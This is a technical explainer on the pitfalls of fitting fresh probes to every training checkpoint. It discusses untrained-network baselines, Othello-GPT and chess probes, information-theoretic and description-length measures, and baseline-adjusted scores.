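# Pitfalls of Training Fresh Probes at Every Training Checkpoint

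## What a per-checkpoint probe measures

Probing tests what information a neural network's activations carry. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, runs many inputs through the network and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the property from the activations, leaving the network's own weights unchanged. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a model of that kind can extract.

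Researchers often want to know when in training this information appeared, so they save copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, along the way. They then fit a new probe to every checkpoint and plot the probes' accuracies against training time. A steep rise in the curve sometimes marks the moment when the network formed a representation, but the curve's height also depends on choices the researcher made about the probe. The board game Othello is useful for examining this measurement because a short program can work out the right answer for every position.

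### A network trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs flip to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The input was only the list of squares played, without the board, the disc colours or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for the same network with random initial weights.

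The board here is the world state, meaning the hidden situation that constrains the sequence. It is easy to tell from the move list whether a square is occupied, since a square is occupied once it appears in the list. Disc colour is harder to work out, because a late move can flip a disc placed in the opening. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether their network, Othello-GPT, also tracked the colours.

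They looked for the answer in the residual stream. For every move in the list the network keeps a running vector (512 numbers in Othello-GPT), and each of its eight layers reads these vectors and adds something to them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next, for the vector at move $i$, as

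$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l} + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h^l(x_i^{l}), \qquad x_i^{l+1} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention heads $\mathrm{Att}_h$ bring in information from earlier moves, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at a single move. The model makes its prediction from the last vector. Later layers can use only the information in these vectors, so a probe for the board also takes them as input.

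A board probe takes one such vector $x$ and returns, for each of the 64 squares, a probability for each of three states. The linear version, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, computes weighted sums of the 512 numbers in $x$ and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. The nonlinear version, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, adds a layer of hidden units. Nanda and colleagues drew on 3.5 million games to train their probe, used 512 more to decide when to stop, and measured accuracy on another 1,000. This held-out accuracy guards against a probe that has merely memorised its training examples. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe on Othello-GPT's layer 5 reaches 99.4% accuracy over 58,000 positions from held-out games, or fewer than one wrong square per board on average.

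### Fresh probes, fixed probes and onset

Let $h_t(x)$ be the activation that checkpoint $t$ produces for input $x$ at some chosen layer, and $z(x)$ the true label. Let $F$ be a probe family, the set of functions that the probe could become, such as all linear maps from the residual stream to the three states. Fitting the probe means searching $F$ for the member with the lowest prediction loss on the probe's training set:

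$$\hat g_t \approx \arg\min_{g \in F} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{loss}\big(g(h_t(x)),\, z(x)\big).$$

A fresh probe is one that the researcher fits anew at each checkpoint. Its score is the share of held-out labels that it predicts correctly:

$$A_t(F) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat g_t(h_t(x)) = z(x)\big].$$

A fixed probe comes from one checkpoint $s$ and goes unchanged to the others:

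$$A_{s \to t}(F) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat g_s(h_t(x)) = z(x)\big].$$

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, call fresh and fixed probes "refit" and "frozen". The old probe $\hat g_s$ belongs to $F$, so the search at checkpoint $t$ could have selected it. A fresh probe should therefore do at least as well as a fixed one, apart from sampling noise and imperfect fitting.

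The first formula uses $\approx$ because the fitting is only approximate. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima, and that adding layers to the probe loses this guarantee. With a nonlinear probe, $A_t(F)$ is the accuracy of the best probe the search happened to find.

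Onset is the first checkpoint at which a chosen measure $M$ reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$T_\tau = \min\{\,t : M_t \ge \tau\,\}.$$

The estimated onset can be no more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained Othello networks for 250 epochs, or passes through the data, and its model release includes copies from epochs 1, 5, 50, 150 and 250. One epoch for a single-game model is 20 million games. If a curve crosses its threshold between the second and third copies, the onset could lie anywhere within a span of 900 million games. Even the earliest copy has already been trained on 20 million games.

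### What moves the score besides the network

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes probing performance as a function of the probe, the network, the dataset that trained the network, and the dataset that trains and tests the probe. In a sweep over the checkpoints of one training run, only the network is being studied. The researcher chose the rest of the measurement. Even if those choices stay the same at every checkpoint, they set the height of the curve, often its shape, and therefore the date of onset.

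The choice of probe family alone can change the conclusion. On the fully trained Othello-GPT, with squares labelled black, white or empty, Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, while their nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form. The two kinds of probe differ in capacity, which is the range of functions a probe can learn given its form, its size, any regularization (penalties that keep its weights small) and the amount of training data.

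Nanda and colleagues then used a linear probe on the same network but changed the labels, marking each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75% to more than 99%. The network encodes "mine" and "yours", and converting that into black and white means reversing the answer on every other move. Colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can compute. Even the 75% is weak evidence that the probe could read colour. Roughly half the squares in an average position are empty, so a probe that separated empty from occupied squares perfectly and guessed every colour at random would score about the same. A linear black-and-white probe refitted at every checkpoint would have ended near 75% accuracy, even though the final network encoded the board almost perfectly.

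A probe's score also depends on its data. Nanda and colleagues' probes needed around 100,000 training samples to converge, and a sweep that gave each checkpoint far fewer would partly measure how fast the probe learns. The inputs can also carry less information about the label in one dataset than in another. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies and probed them for the studies' combined precision. When the data shifted towards noisier studies, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance that it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and the best score obtainable from the full input fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Before the shift, the probe recovered 78% of the range between the score obtainable from simple inputs and the best score obtainable from the full input. It recovered 82% afterwards, so the fall in $R^2$ does not show that the representation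 was damaged.

If a researcher tries every layer and keeps the best, the final score will be too high unless the layer is chosen on separate data. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own older sweeps from their evidence because they had chosen its best layer by test accuracy.

The choice of threshold can change the measured onset even when the network and probes stay the same. Li and colleagues' linear black-and-white probes scored between 71% and 73% on the network with random weights, depending on the layer, and at most 79.6% on the trained one. A threshold of 70% would put the onset at step zero, a threshold of 75% would put it somewhere during training, and a threshold of 80% would not be met even by the trained network.

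### Recoverable, encoded as before, and in use

People who read a probe curve tend to have three different questions in mind: whether the property can be recovered from the activations, whether the network encodes it in the same way as at an earlier checkpoint, and whether the network uses the information to produce its output.

$A_t(F)$ is evidence only about recovery, and only when compared with a baseline. Here, a property is decodable if a stated kind of probe can predict it from activations better than a stated baseline. For the Othello board, the lowest baseline, always answering "empty", is right for about 53% of squares. Nanda and colleagues report that guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game gets 61.8%. The untrained baseline, which is the same probe's accuracy on the same architecture with random initial weights, is usually harder to beat. A control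 task adds a further check by giving the probe arbitrary labels to see how much it can learn by itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A fresh probe can score high at two checkpoints even if the encoding changed between them. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled square names. Linear probes could read the board in both games, but their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.03, no higher than random directions. After one set was rotated to best match the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned by the same method. So the network represented both games with the same structure, but in different orientations. Two checkpoints can also differ in this way, which is called representation drift. A fresh probe hides the drift because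 it is fitted to the new orientation each time, while a fixed probe is sensitive to it.

Neither kind of probe shows whether the network uses the decoded information. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave the language model Pythia-1.4B prompts that paired six names with six tasks, followed by distracting text and a question about one of the names. At the last checkpoint, the model answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials. In 225 of those, a probe on its activations ranked the correct task first. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers edit the activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes accordingly. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, did this for Othello and three simplified versions of the game. Probes decoded the board well in all four, but edits along the probes' directions worked less well with each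 simplification of the rules.

### How probing across training began

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They probed a small image classifier at the start and end of its training, and a larger one, Inception v3, at four moments over two weeks. Later studies of language models used much denser checkpoints. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, trained linear probes on the language model ALBERT throughout a run of a million steps. Accuracy on parts of speech and phrase structure rose sharply in the first 100,000 steps and then stayed level. This pattern is called saturation, because the score is near its ceiling and no longer reflects change.

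*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for later sweeps. Liu and colleagues retrained the language model RoBERTa, saved about 62 checkpoints, most closely spaced at the beginning, and ran the same tests on each. Some tests used the model's own predictions. Others needed a new linear classifier at every checkpoint, and on these 97% of the improvement came within the first fifth of training. Liu and colleagues also proposed an early measure of onset, "Learning Progress-x%", which is the number of updates it takes to reach x% of the best score in the whole run. Because the threshold depends on that best score, a longer run with a higher peak can move the onset later even if the early checkpoints are unchanged. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) also examined RoBERTa checkpoints and found a similar order, with syntax levelling off early while tasks that depend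 on meaning went on improving. Chiang and colleagues had found no general improvement in factual knowledge. Liu and colleagues did find some, and attributed the disagreement to the choice of tests.

The usual practice is to train a new probe at each checkpoint, because activations change as a network trains and an old probe soon points in the wrong directions. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A researcher who saw only that decline might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the information. Training separate probes avoids this mistake. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), for example, trains a new linear classifier for each epoch it examines, and the classifiers share no weights.

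Jayabahu (2026) argues in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a difference between two refitted probes can come from the representation or from the probe, and that refitting cannot separate the two. A fresh probe also adapts to whatever is present at step zero, before training. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues replaced their linear classifiers with MLPs. On a RoBERTa with random weights, the MLPs scored much higher than the linear classifiers, in some cases nearly matching the highest score recorded.

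## Why a fresh probe can succeed on an untrained network

MLP probes could score well on an untrained RoBERTa because the network computes its activations from the input, and the input already determines many of the probed properties. Random weights transform the input but don't necessarily lose any of its information. They can even make that information easier for a simple probe to extract than it was from the original input.

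### The information is there at step zero

Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the world state and $R_t = h_t(X)$ the activations at checkpoint $t$. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $Z$ in bits, and the mutual information $I(Z;X) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$ is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces it. Because the network computes $R_t$ from $X$ alone, the data-processing inequality applies at every checkpoint:

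$$I(Z; R_t) \le I(Z; X).$$

In Othello, the move list $X$ determines the board $Z$, so $H(Z \mid X) = 0$. The input already contains all the information about the board, and training cannot add any.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this inequality against the usual account of probing. Suppose that a network never gives two different inputs the same activations. In principle one could then invert the network, recover the input and apply the inequality a second time:

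$$I(Z;X) \ge I(Z;R) \ge I\big(Z; h^{-1}(R)\big) = I(Z;X).$$

The two ends are equal, so the activations hold exactly as much information about $Z$ as the input does. For the language model BERT, this means that the word vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would give insight into the language but not into the representation. If the argument holds at every checkpoint, the true mutual information stays constant throughout training and has no onset.

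In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, with probability one, different prompts produce different last-token activations in decoder-only transformers, the family that includes Othello-GPT. They take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. If every component is real-analytic (smooth enough for a power series to describe it locally), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of making the vectors equal. A gradient descent step cannot concentrate such a distribution on a set with no volume, so the vectors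 also stay distinct through any finite number of training steps. The researchers also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

The proof covers activation functions such as GELU and tanh but not ReLU, and coarse rounding can merge vectors that were distinct. Before the first attention layer, the vector at a given move reflects only that move and its position in the list, so no probe can recover the board from it. Even distinct vectors can be very hard to decode. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstruct the exact prompt from the vectors at all its positions by testing candidate tokens one position at a time. Recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

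Mutual information ignores this difficulty, so it is a poor guide to real probes. In the experiments of Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's vectors yielded 0.13 bits less information about Turkish parts of speech than fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory BERT's vectors cannot hold less information, but the probe had failed to learn the mapping from a finite treebank. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) later accounted for this limitation by measuring the information available to an agent that starts with prior beliefs and has seen a given amount of data. Processing can add information for such an agent, but it can also leave the agent worse off. With very little data, the agent did worse with high-dimensional vectors such as BERT's than with label frequencies alone.

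Training therefore mainly changes how easily a probe can extract the information. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues recommended always using the best-performing probe available, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. That advice is sound for estimating mutual information, but it makes it harder to tell when a representation formed during training, because a stronger probe produces a flatter curve across checkpoints.

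### A random layer and the XOR of two bits

The smallest example has two input bits, $a$ and $b$, and the label "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ. A linear probe computes $w_1a + w_2b + c$ and outputs 1 if the result is positive. It is correct on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ only if $w_2 + c > 0$ and $w_1 + c > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c > 0$. It is correct on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ only if $c \le 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + c \le 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c \le 0$, so no choice of $w_1$, $w_2$ and $c$ is correct on all four inputs. There are 16 ways to label the four inputs with zeros and ones, and a linear probe can produce all of them except XOR and its opposite.

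The bits then pass through four ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero. This example uses weights chosen to give round numbers.

| Input $(a,b)$ | $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
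| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals XOR in every row. Nor is XOR special. The four activation vectors are linearly independent, so for any labels $y_{00}, y_{01}, y_{10}, y_{11}$ the sum

$$y_{01}h_1 + (y_{11} - 2y_{01})h_2 + (y_{10} - y_{01})h_3 + y_{00}h_4$$

reproduces them exactly. All 16 labelings are now linearly readable, including any that someone might pick by tossing a coin. The layer does not represent XOR in particular.

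Random weights work just as well whenever they map the four inputs to linearly independent vectors. A layer of four random units will often fail, because some units may output zero on all four inputs, but the chance of success approaches one as the layer widens. Disc colour in Othello has the same XOR form.

The example doesn't cover generalization, because its probe trains on every possible input. A board probe must predict labels for positions outside its training data. At most 512 activation vectors of 512 numbers can be linearly independent, and a board probe may train on millions of positions, so it cannot fit arbitrary labels for all of them. It can succeed on held-out games from an untrained network only if the labels vary with the activations in some regular way.

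### When random features are enough

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, state conditions under which random features support accurate linear decoding over a whole distribution of inputs. The quantities to decode are $k$ latents, meaning hidden numbers behind each input such as an object's coordinates. The network supplies $d$ features, drawn independently at random, and no feature exceeds $K$ in absolute value. Multiplying a random feature's values at two inputs and averaging over all possible draws gives a kernel, a measure of how similar the inputs are. The inputs must form a compact space, the kernel must be continuous, and each latent must belong to the family of functions that the kernel generates (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space) with a norm of at most $R$. Functions that vary gently, by the kernel's measure of similarity,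 have a small norm. If

$$d \ge \frac{kK^2R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is a linear map $W$ that decodes the latents with a small mean squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_x \lVert W f_{\text{rand}}(x) - z(x) \rVert^2 \le \epsilon.$$

The proof uses the fact that any latent in that family is a weighted average over all possible random features. The $d$ features in the network are a sample from them, so applying the same weights to this sample estimates the latent with an expected squared error of at most $K^2R^2/d$. Summing this error over the $k$ latents and applying Markov's inequality gives the bound. With two latents, $K = R = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 4,000 features.

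The proposition shows that a good $W$ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will find it from a given number of examples. An untrained transformer also doesn't meet the conditions exactly, because its features share weights and so are not independent draws. For Othello, the main obstacle is probably $R$. Changing a single early move can reverse colours across the board, and a function that changes this abruptly may need far more random features than any real network has.

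In the simulation that accompanies the proposition, the latents vary smoothly. They are two numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which pass through a fixed set of 256 random cosine functions and then into a two-layer ReLU network whose width ranges from 4 to 1,024. Kutluozen and colleagues compared random networks with networks trained to output the latents through a linear readout. A linear probe on the random network reached an $R^2$ close to 1 at a width of about 100, matching the trained networks. In a network at least that wide, fresh linear probes would score near the maximum from the first checkpoint, so their curve could not show the learning.

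They then ran the prediction in the other direction. Reverse predictivity is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear map can predict from the latents. If $f = Az + \mu + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $z$, it equals

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)A^\top)}{\mathrm{tr}(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)A^\top) + \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon)}.$$

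Suppose an activation vector has 100 components of equal variance. Two are the latents, and the other 98 have no linear relation to them. A probe can predict the latents perfectly, so the forward $R^2$ is 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.02.

In the simulation, the reverse $R^2$ of random networks levelled off near 0.2. At width 1,024, networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reached 0.9935, and networks trained without it reached 0.7841. All the trained networks had a forward $R^2$ of 1.000. Training had thus reorganised the activations around the latents, but the forward probe did not detect the change. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because reading a latent from a low-variance direction takes large readout weights.

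How far this carries over to large networks is less clear, and the study's other experiments all concern vision models. On drawn scenes with known object positions, the image model DINOv3 had a forward $R^2$ of 0.88 after training. With random weights it had 0.33, or 0.66 once the researchers tuned the probe's regularization, so the untrained network had not caught up at 768 features. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. Reverse predictivity does not reliably track training progress either, since on two other image datasets the trained model decoded better than the random one but scored lower in reverse. A network also gets a low reverse score if it encodes a latent faithfully along a curve or in a few low-variance directions. The study did not test Othello networks.

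### Measuring the effort of extraction

Two measures from 2020 replace the question of whether a probe can succeed with that of how much it has to do.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that an observer is able to use:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid R) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 g[R](Z)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid R).$$

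The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the predictor receives no activations, and the family must include predictors that ignore them. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. With linear predictors and Gaussian errors, it is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its subject as the plain text. A reader who cannot break the code cannot use the encrypted message, so decrypting it creates usable information for that reader.

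The XOR example shows the same effect without a decryption key. Let the two bits be fair coin tosses and let $\mathcal V$ contain the linear probes that output probabilities. The mutual information between the bits and their XOR is 1 bit, but the usable information is 0 bits because the best linear probe outputs 50% for every input. After the untrained ReLU layer, the usable information is 1 bit.

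Usable information therefore still needs an untrained baseline. Its checkpoint curve starts at whatever level the probe can read from the random network, and only the rise above that level is due to training. As long as $\mathcal V$ can express the label frequencies, enlarging it can only raise the curve, up to the mutual information, which is the same at every checkpoint. Usable information does have an advantage over accuracy near the ceiling. If a probe's probability for the right answer goes from 0.9 to 0.99, its accuracy stays the same, but its log loss on that label falls from 0.15 bits to 0.01.

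A fresh probe's performance can fall as well as rise during training. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) plotted a closely related quantity over training, using small neural networks as the probes. In one task, which is in effect XOR, the network must choose left or right based on the main colour of a checkerboard and which side the target of that colour is on. After training, the last layer of a small network held 1 bit of usable information about direction and almost none about colour. They also trained an image classifier to tell only whether a picture's class number was odd or even. Usable information about which of the ten classes it was rose early in training and disappeared around epoch 100, so probing only the final checkpoint would have missed it.

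*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from probes to the network's own learning. It defines "epiplexity" as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, which is roughly the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss. This estimate uses no labels, so it cannot show when the network forms a particular representation, such as that of the board.

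The second measure is minimum description length. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations $r_1, \dots, r_n$ but only Alice has the labels $z_1, \dots, z_n$, and she must send them in as few bits as possible. With $C$ classes and no probe, each label costs $\log_2 C$ bits. In the "online" version she sends a first block at that price. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and retrain:

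$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(z_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big).$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks and $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights at that stage. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. The "variational" version counts the probe directly, by adding the bits needed to describe its weights to the bits needed to encode the labels given its predictions.

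Suppose board probes at two checkpoints both reach 99% accuracy, but one needs 1,000 labelled squares and the other needs 100,000. The accuracy curve is flat between the checkpoints, but the slower probe's online code is longer by up to 1.58 bits for each of the extra 99,000 labels, or up to about 157,000 bits in total.

Voita and Titov compared the language model ELMo with a version whose layers above the word embeddings had random weights. The results for the first of those layers, with code lengths in thousands of bits, include these:

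| Task | Accuracy, trained / random | Online code, trained / random | Variational code, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 192 / 294 | 209 / 273 |
| Dependencies | 94.0% / 90.3% | 74 / 106 | 80 / 103 |
| Named entities | 95.0% / 93.5% | 27 / 35 | 27 / 34 |
| Coreference | 92.9% / 90.7% | 51 / 65 | 50.3 / 54.5 |

They argue that code length separates trained from random networks where accuracy barely does. The contrast is partly due to reporting accuracy instead of error. On part-of-speech tagging, the error rate nearly doubles for the random network, from 2.2% to 4.3%, while the online code grows by about half. The online and variational codes also do not always agree. For coreference on layer 2, the variational code is slightly shorter for the random network. And because the random network kept ELMo's trained embeddings, it is not equivalent to a checkpoint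 from step zero. A better argument for code length is its stability. With one random seed, the part-of-speech probe scored higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another seed the order reversed (97.38% against 97.48%). The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly. Late checkpoints of one training run can differ in accuracy by similarly small margins.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, applied the variational code to real checkpoints. They trained linear probes for nine language tasks on copies of BERT from five training runs, between step zero and step two million. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. For parts of speech, the score then levelled off but the code kept getting shorter, so the labels were still becoming easier to extract. On coreference and two reasoning tasks, the scores gained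 little while the code kept getting shorter.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues plot each code length as a percentage of its value at step zero, so the untrained network is the baseline. Every curve therefore starts at 100%, whether the probe on the random network scored above 60%, as it did for parts of speech, or no better than chance.

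## Experiments with untrained networks and shuffled training data

Published measurements of how well probes perform on randomly initialized networks vary widely, even for a single architecture. For Othello-GPT, two such measurements differ by more than 30 percentage points.

### Random weights in Othello, chess and elsewhere

Li and colleagues fitted the same black, white or empty probes to Othello-GPT with random weights and with trained weights. Their error rates include these:

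| Probe | Random weights, layer 1 | Random weights, layer 8 | Trained, layer 1 | Trained, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 28.9% | 21.9% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.5% | 26.4% | 11.3% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so probes on the random network avoid almost half of those errors. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, the error rates had standard deviations of at most 0.1 percentage points.

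These probes were probably detecting which squares were occupied. A probe that detected occupancy perfectly but guessed the colours would have an error rate of about 23.5%. Every probe on the random network did worse than that, so all of these scores could be reached without any information about colour.

Nanda and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to a randomly initialised network, but its accuracy was only 34% to 37%, depending on the layer. That is close to random guessing among three labels and well below the 53% for always answering "empty". Their use of "mine" and "yours" labels cannot explain the low score, because it doesn't change which squares are labelled empty. The data split may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues split individual positions at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and validation sets, while Nanda and colleagues tested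 on separate games. But even on separate games, a probe that had learned only how common empty squares are would have beaten 37%. The low figures therefore seem to reflect a failure to fit the probe more than the properties of the random network.

Their frequency baseline, the 61.8% for guessing each square's most common state at each move, is more informative.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports a result in chess close to that of Li and colleagues. Karvonen trained transformers on the text of 16 million human games, then used linear probes to classify each square into one of 13 states (blank, or one of six piece types in either colour). The probes were right on 99.6% of squares for a trained 16-layer network and on 74.7% for the same network with random weights. Probes for whether a player's rating was below 1550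 or above 2050 were 90.5% accurate on the trained network and 69.3% accurate on the random one.

Training sometimes adds almost nothing to a probe's performance. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to decode chemical properties from a network trained to design molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property, and slightly higher for molecular size and weight. In *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, Zahorodnii (2025) trained recurrent networks to predict the next observation in a version of the game Flappy Bird. After ordinary training, several features of the game state were no easier to decode than from an untrained network. They became easier to decode only when Zahorodnii added a probe's error to the training loss, even though that probe targeted other features.

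A single untrained network is also only one random draw, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones. If $b$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is $(1+b)/(B+1)$. In a test on film reviews, sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. A non-significant result doesn't prove that training added nothing, and the trained network's advantage on sentiment did grow in the later layers. In a checkpoint sweep, repeating the step-zero measurement with other random seeds would show how much the baseline varies.

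### Reading a curve against its baseline

Let $A_0$ be the untrained baseline and $A_t$ the fresh probe's accuracy at checkpoint $t$. The baseline-adjusted score is the share of the distance from the baseline to perfect accuracy that the probe has covered:

$$S_t = \frac{A_t - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For Karvonen's 16-layer network, $A_0$ is 74.7% and the trained network's accuracy is 99.6%, so its adjusted score is $0.249/0.253$, or 98%. The table shows the accuracy an intermediate checkpoint would need for a given adjusted score, both for this network and for an invented property with a baseline of 10%.

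| Adjusted score $S_t$ | Accuracy if $A_0$ = 10% | Accuracy if $A_0$ = 74.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 74.7% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 81.0% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Covering half the distance adds 45 points of accuracy for the invented property but less than 13 for the chess board. On an axis from 0% to 100%, the chess curve would look nearly flat. A common threshold of 90% accuracy would also fall at 89% of the distance for the invented property but at 60% for the chess board.

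For a single property, the adjustment only stretches the axis, leaving the order of the checkpoints and the relative steepness of each rise unchanged. It is therefore mainly useful for comparing curves or setting a common threshold. It also stretches noise. An error of half a point in $A_t$ moves $S_t$ by two points when the baseline is 74.7% and by ten when it is 95%.

A faulty baseline can distort the score much more. Suppose an Othello checkpoint tracks occupancy perfectly but guesses every colour, giving an accuracy of about 76.5%. Its adjusted score is 12% if the baseline is the best linear score on Li and colleagues' random network (73.3%), 38% if it is Nanda and colleagues' frequency baseline, and 64% if it is the score on Nanda and colleagues' random network at the layer where their trained one scored best. With the last baseline, a network with no colour information could appear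 to have learned most of the board.

The formula also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible. That holds for a chess or Othello board, which the moves determine, but not for a player's rating. Karvonen's rating probe has an adjusted score of 69%, and some of the missing 31% may be information that the game record doesn't contain. Garg replaces both ends of the scale:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

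The floor is the best score possible from a stated set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. Researchers usually have to estimate the ceiling, and too low an estimate inflates $U$. Garg leaves scores unadjusted when the estimated floor is well below chance. Similar caution makes sense when a random-network probe scores worse than a constant guess.

### Controlling for position

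Simple inputs often include an item's place in the sequence. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) probed the language model Qwen3-32B as it handled customer requests by calling a simulated shop's systems. For each pair of calls, the probe had to predict whether the later call used the earlier call's output. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked pair, so 0.5 is chance.

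| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained activations | 0.869 |
| Positions of the calls only | 0.792 |
| Random-weight activations | 0.755 |
| Random-weight activations and positions | 0.738 |

The random-weight probe clearly beat probes trained on randomly permuted labels, so by that test the untrained network appeared to carry information about the links. But a predictor that used no activations, only five numbers such as the position of each call and the distance between them, did better. The random network's embedding layer scored only 0.533, so the signal must have come from its later layers. Sun and Kazakov attribute it to the architecture's position encoding.

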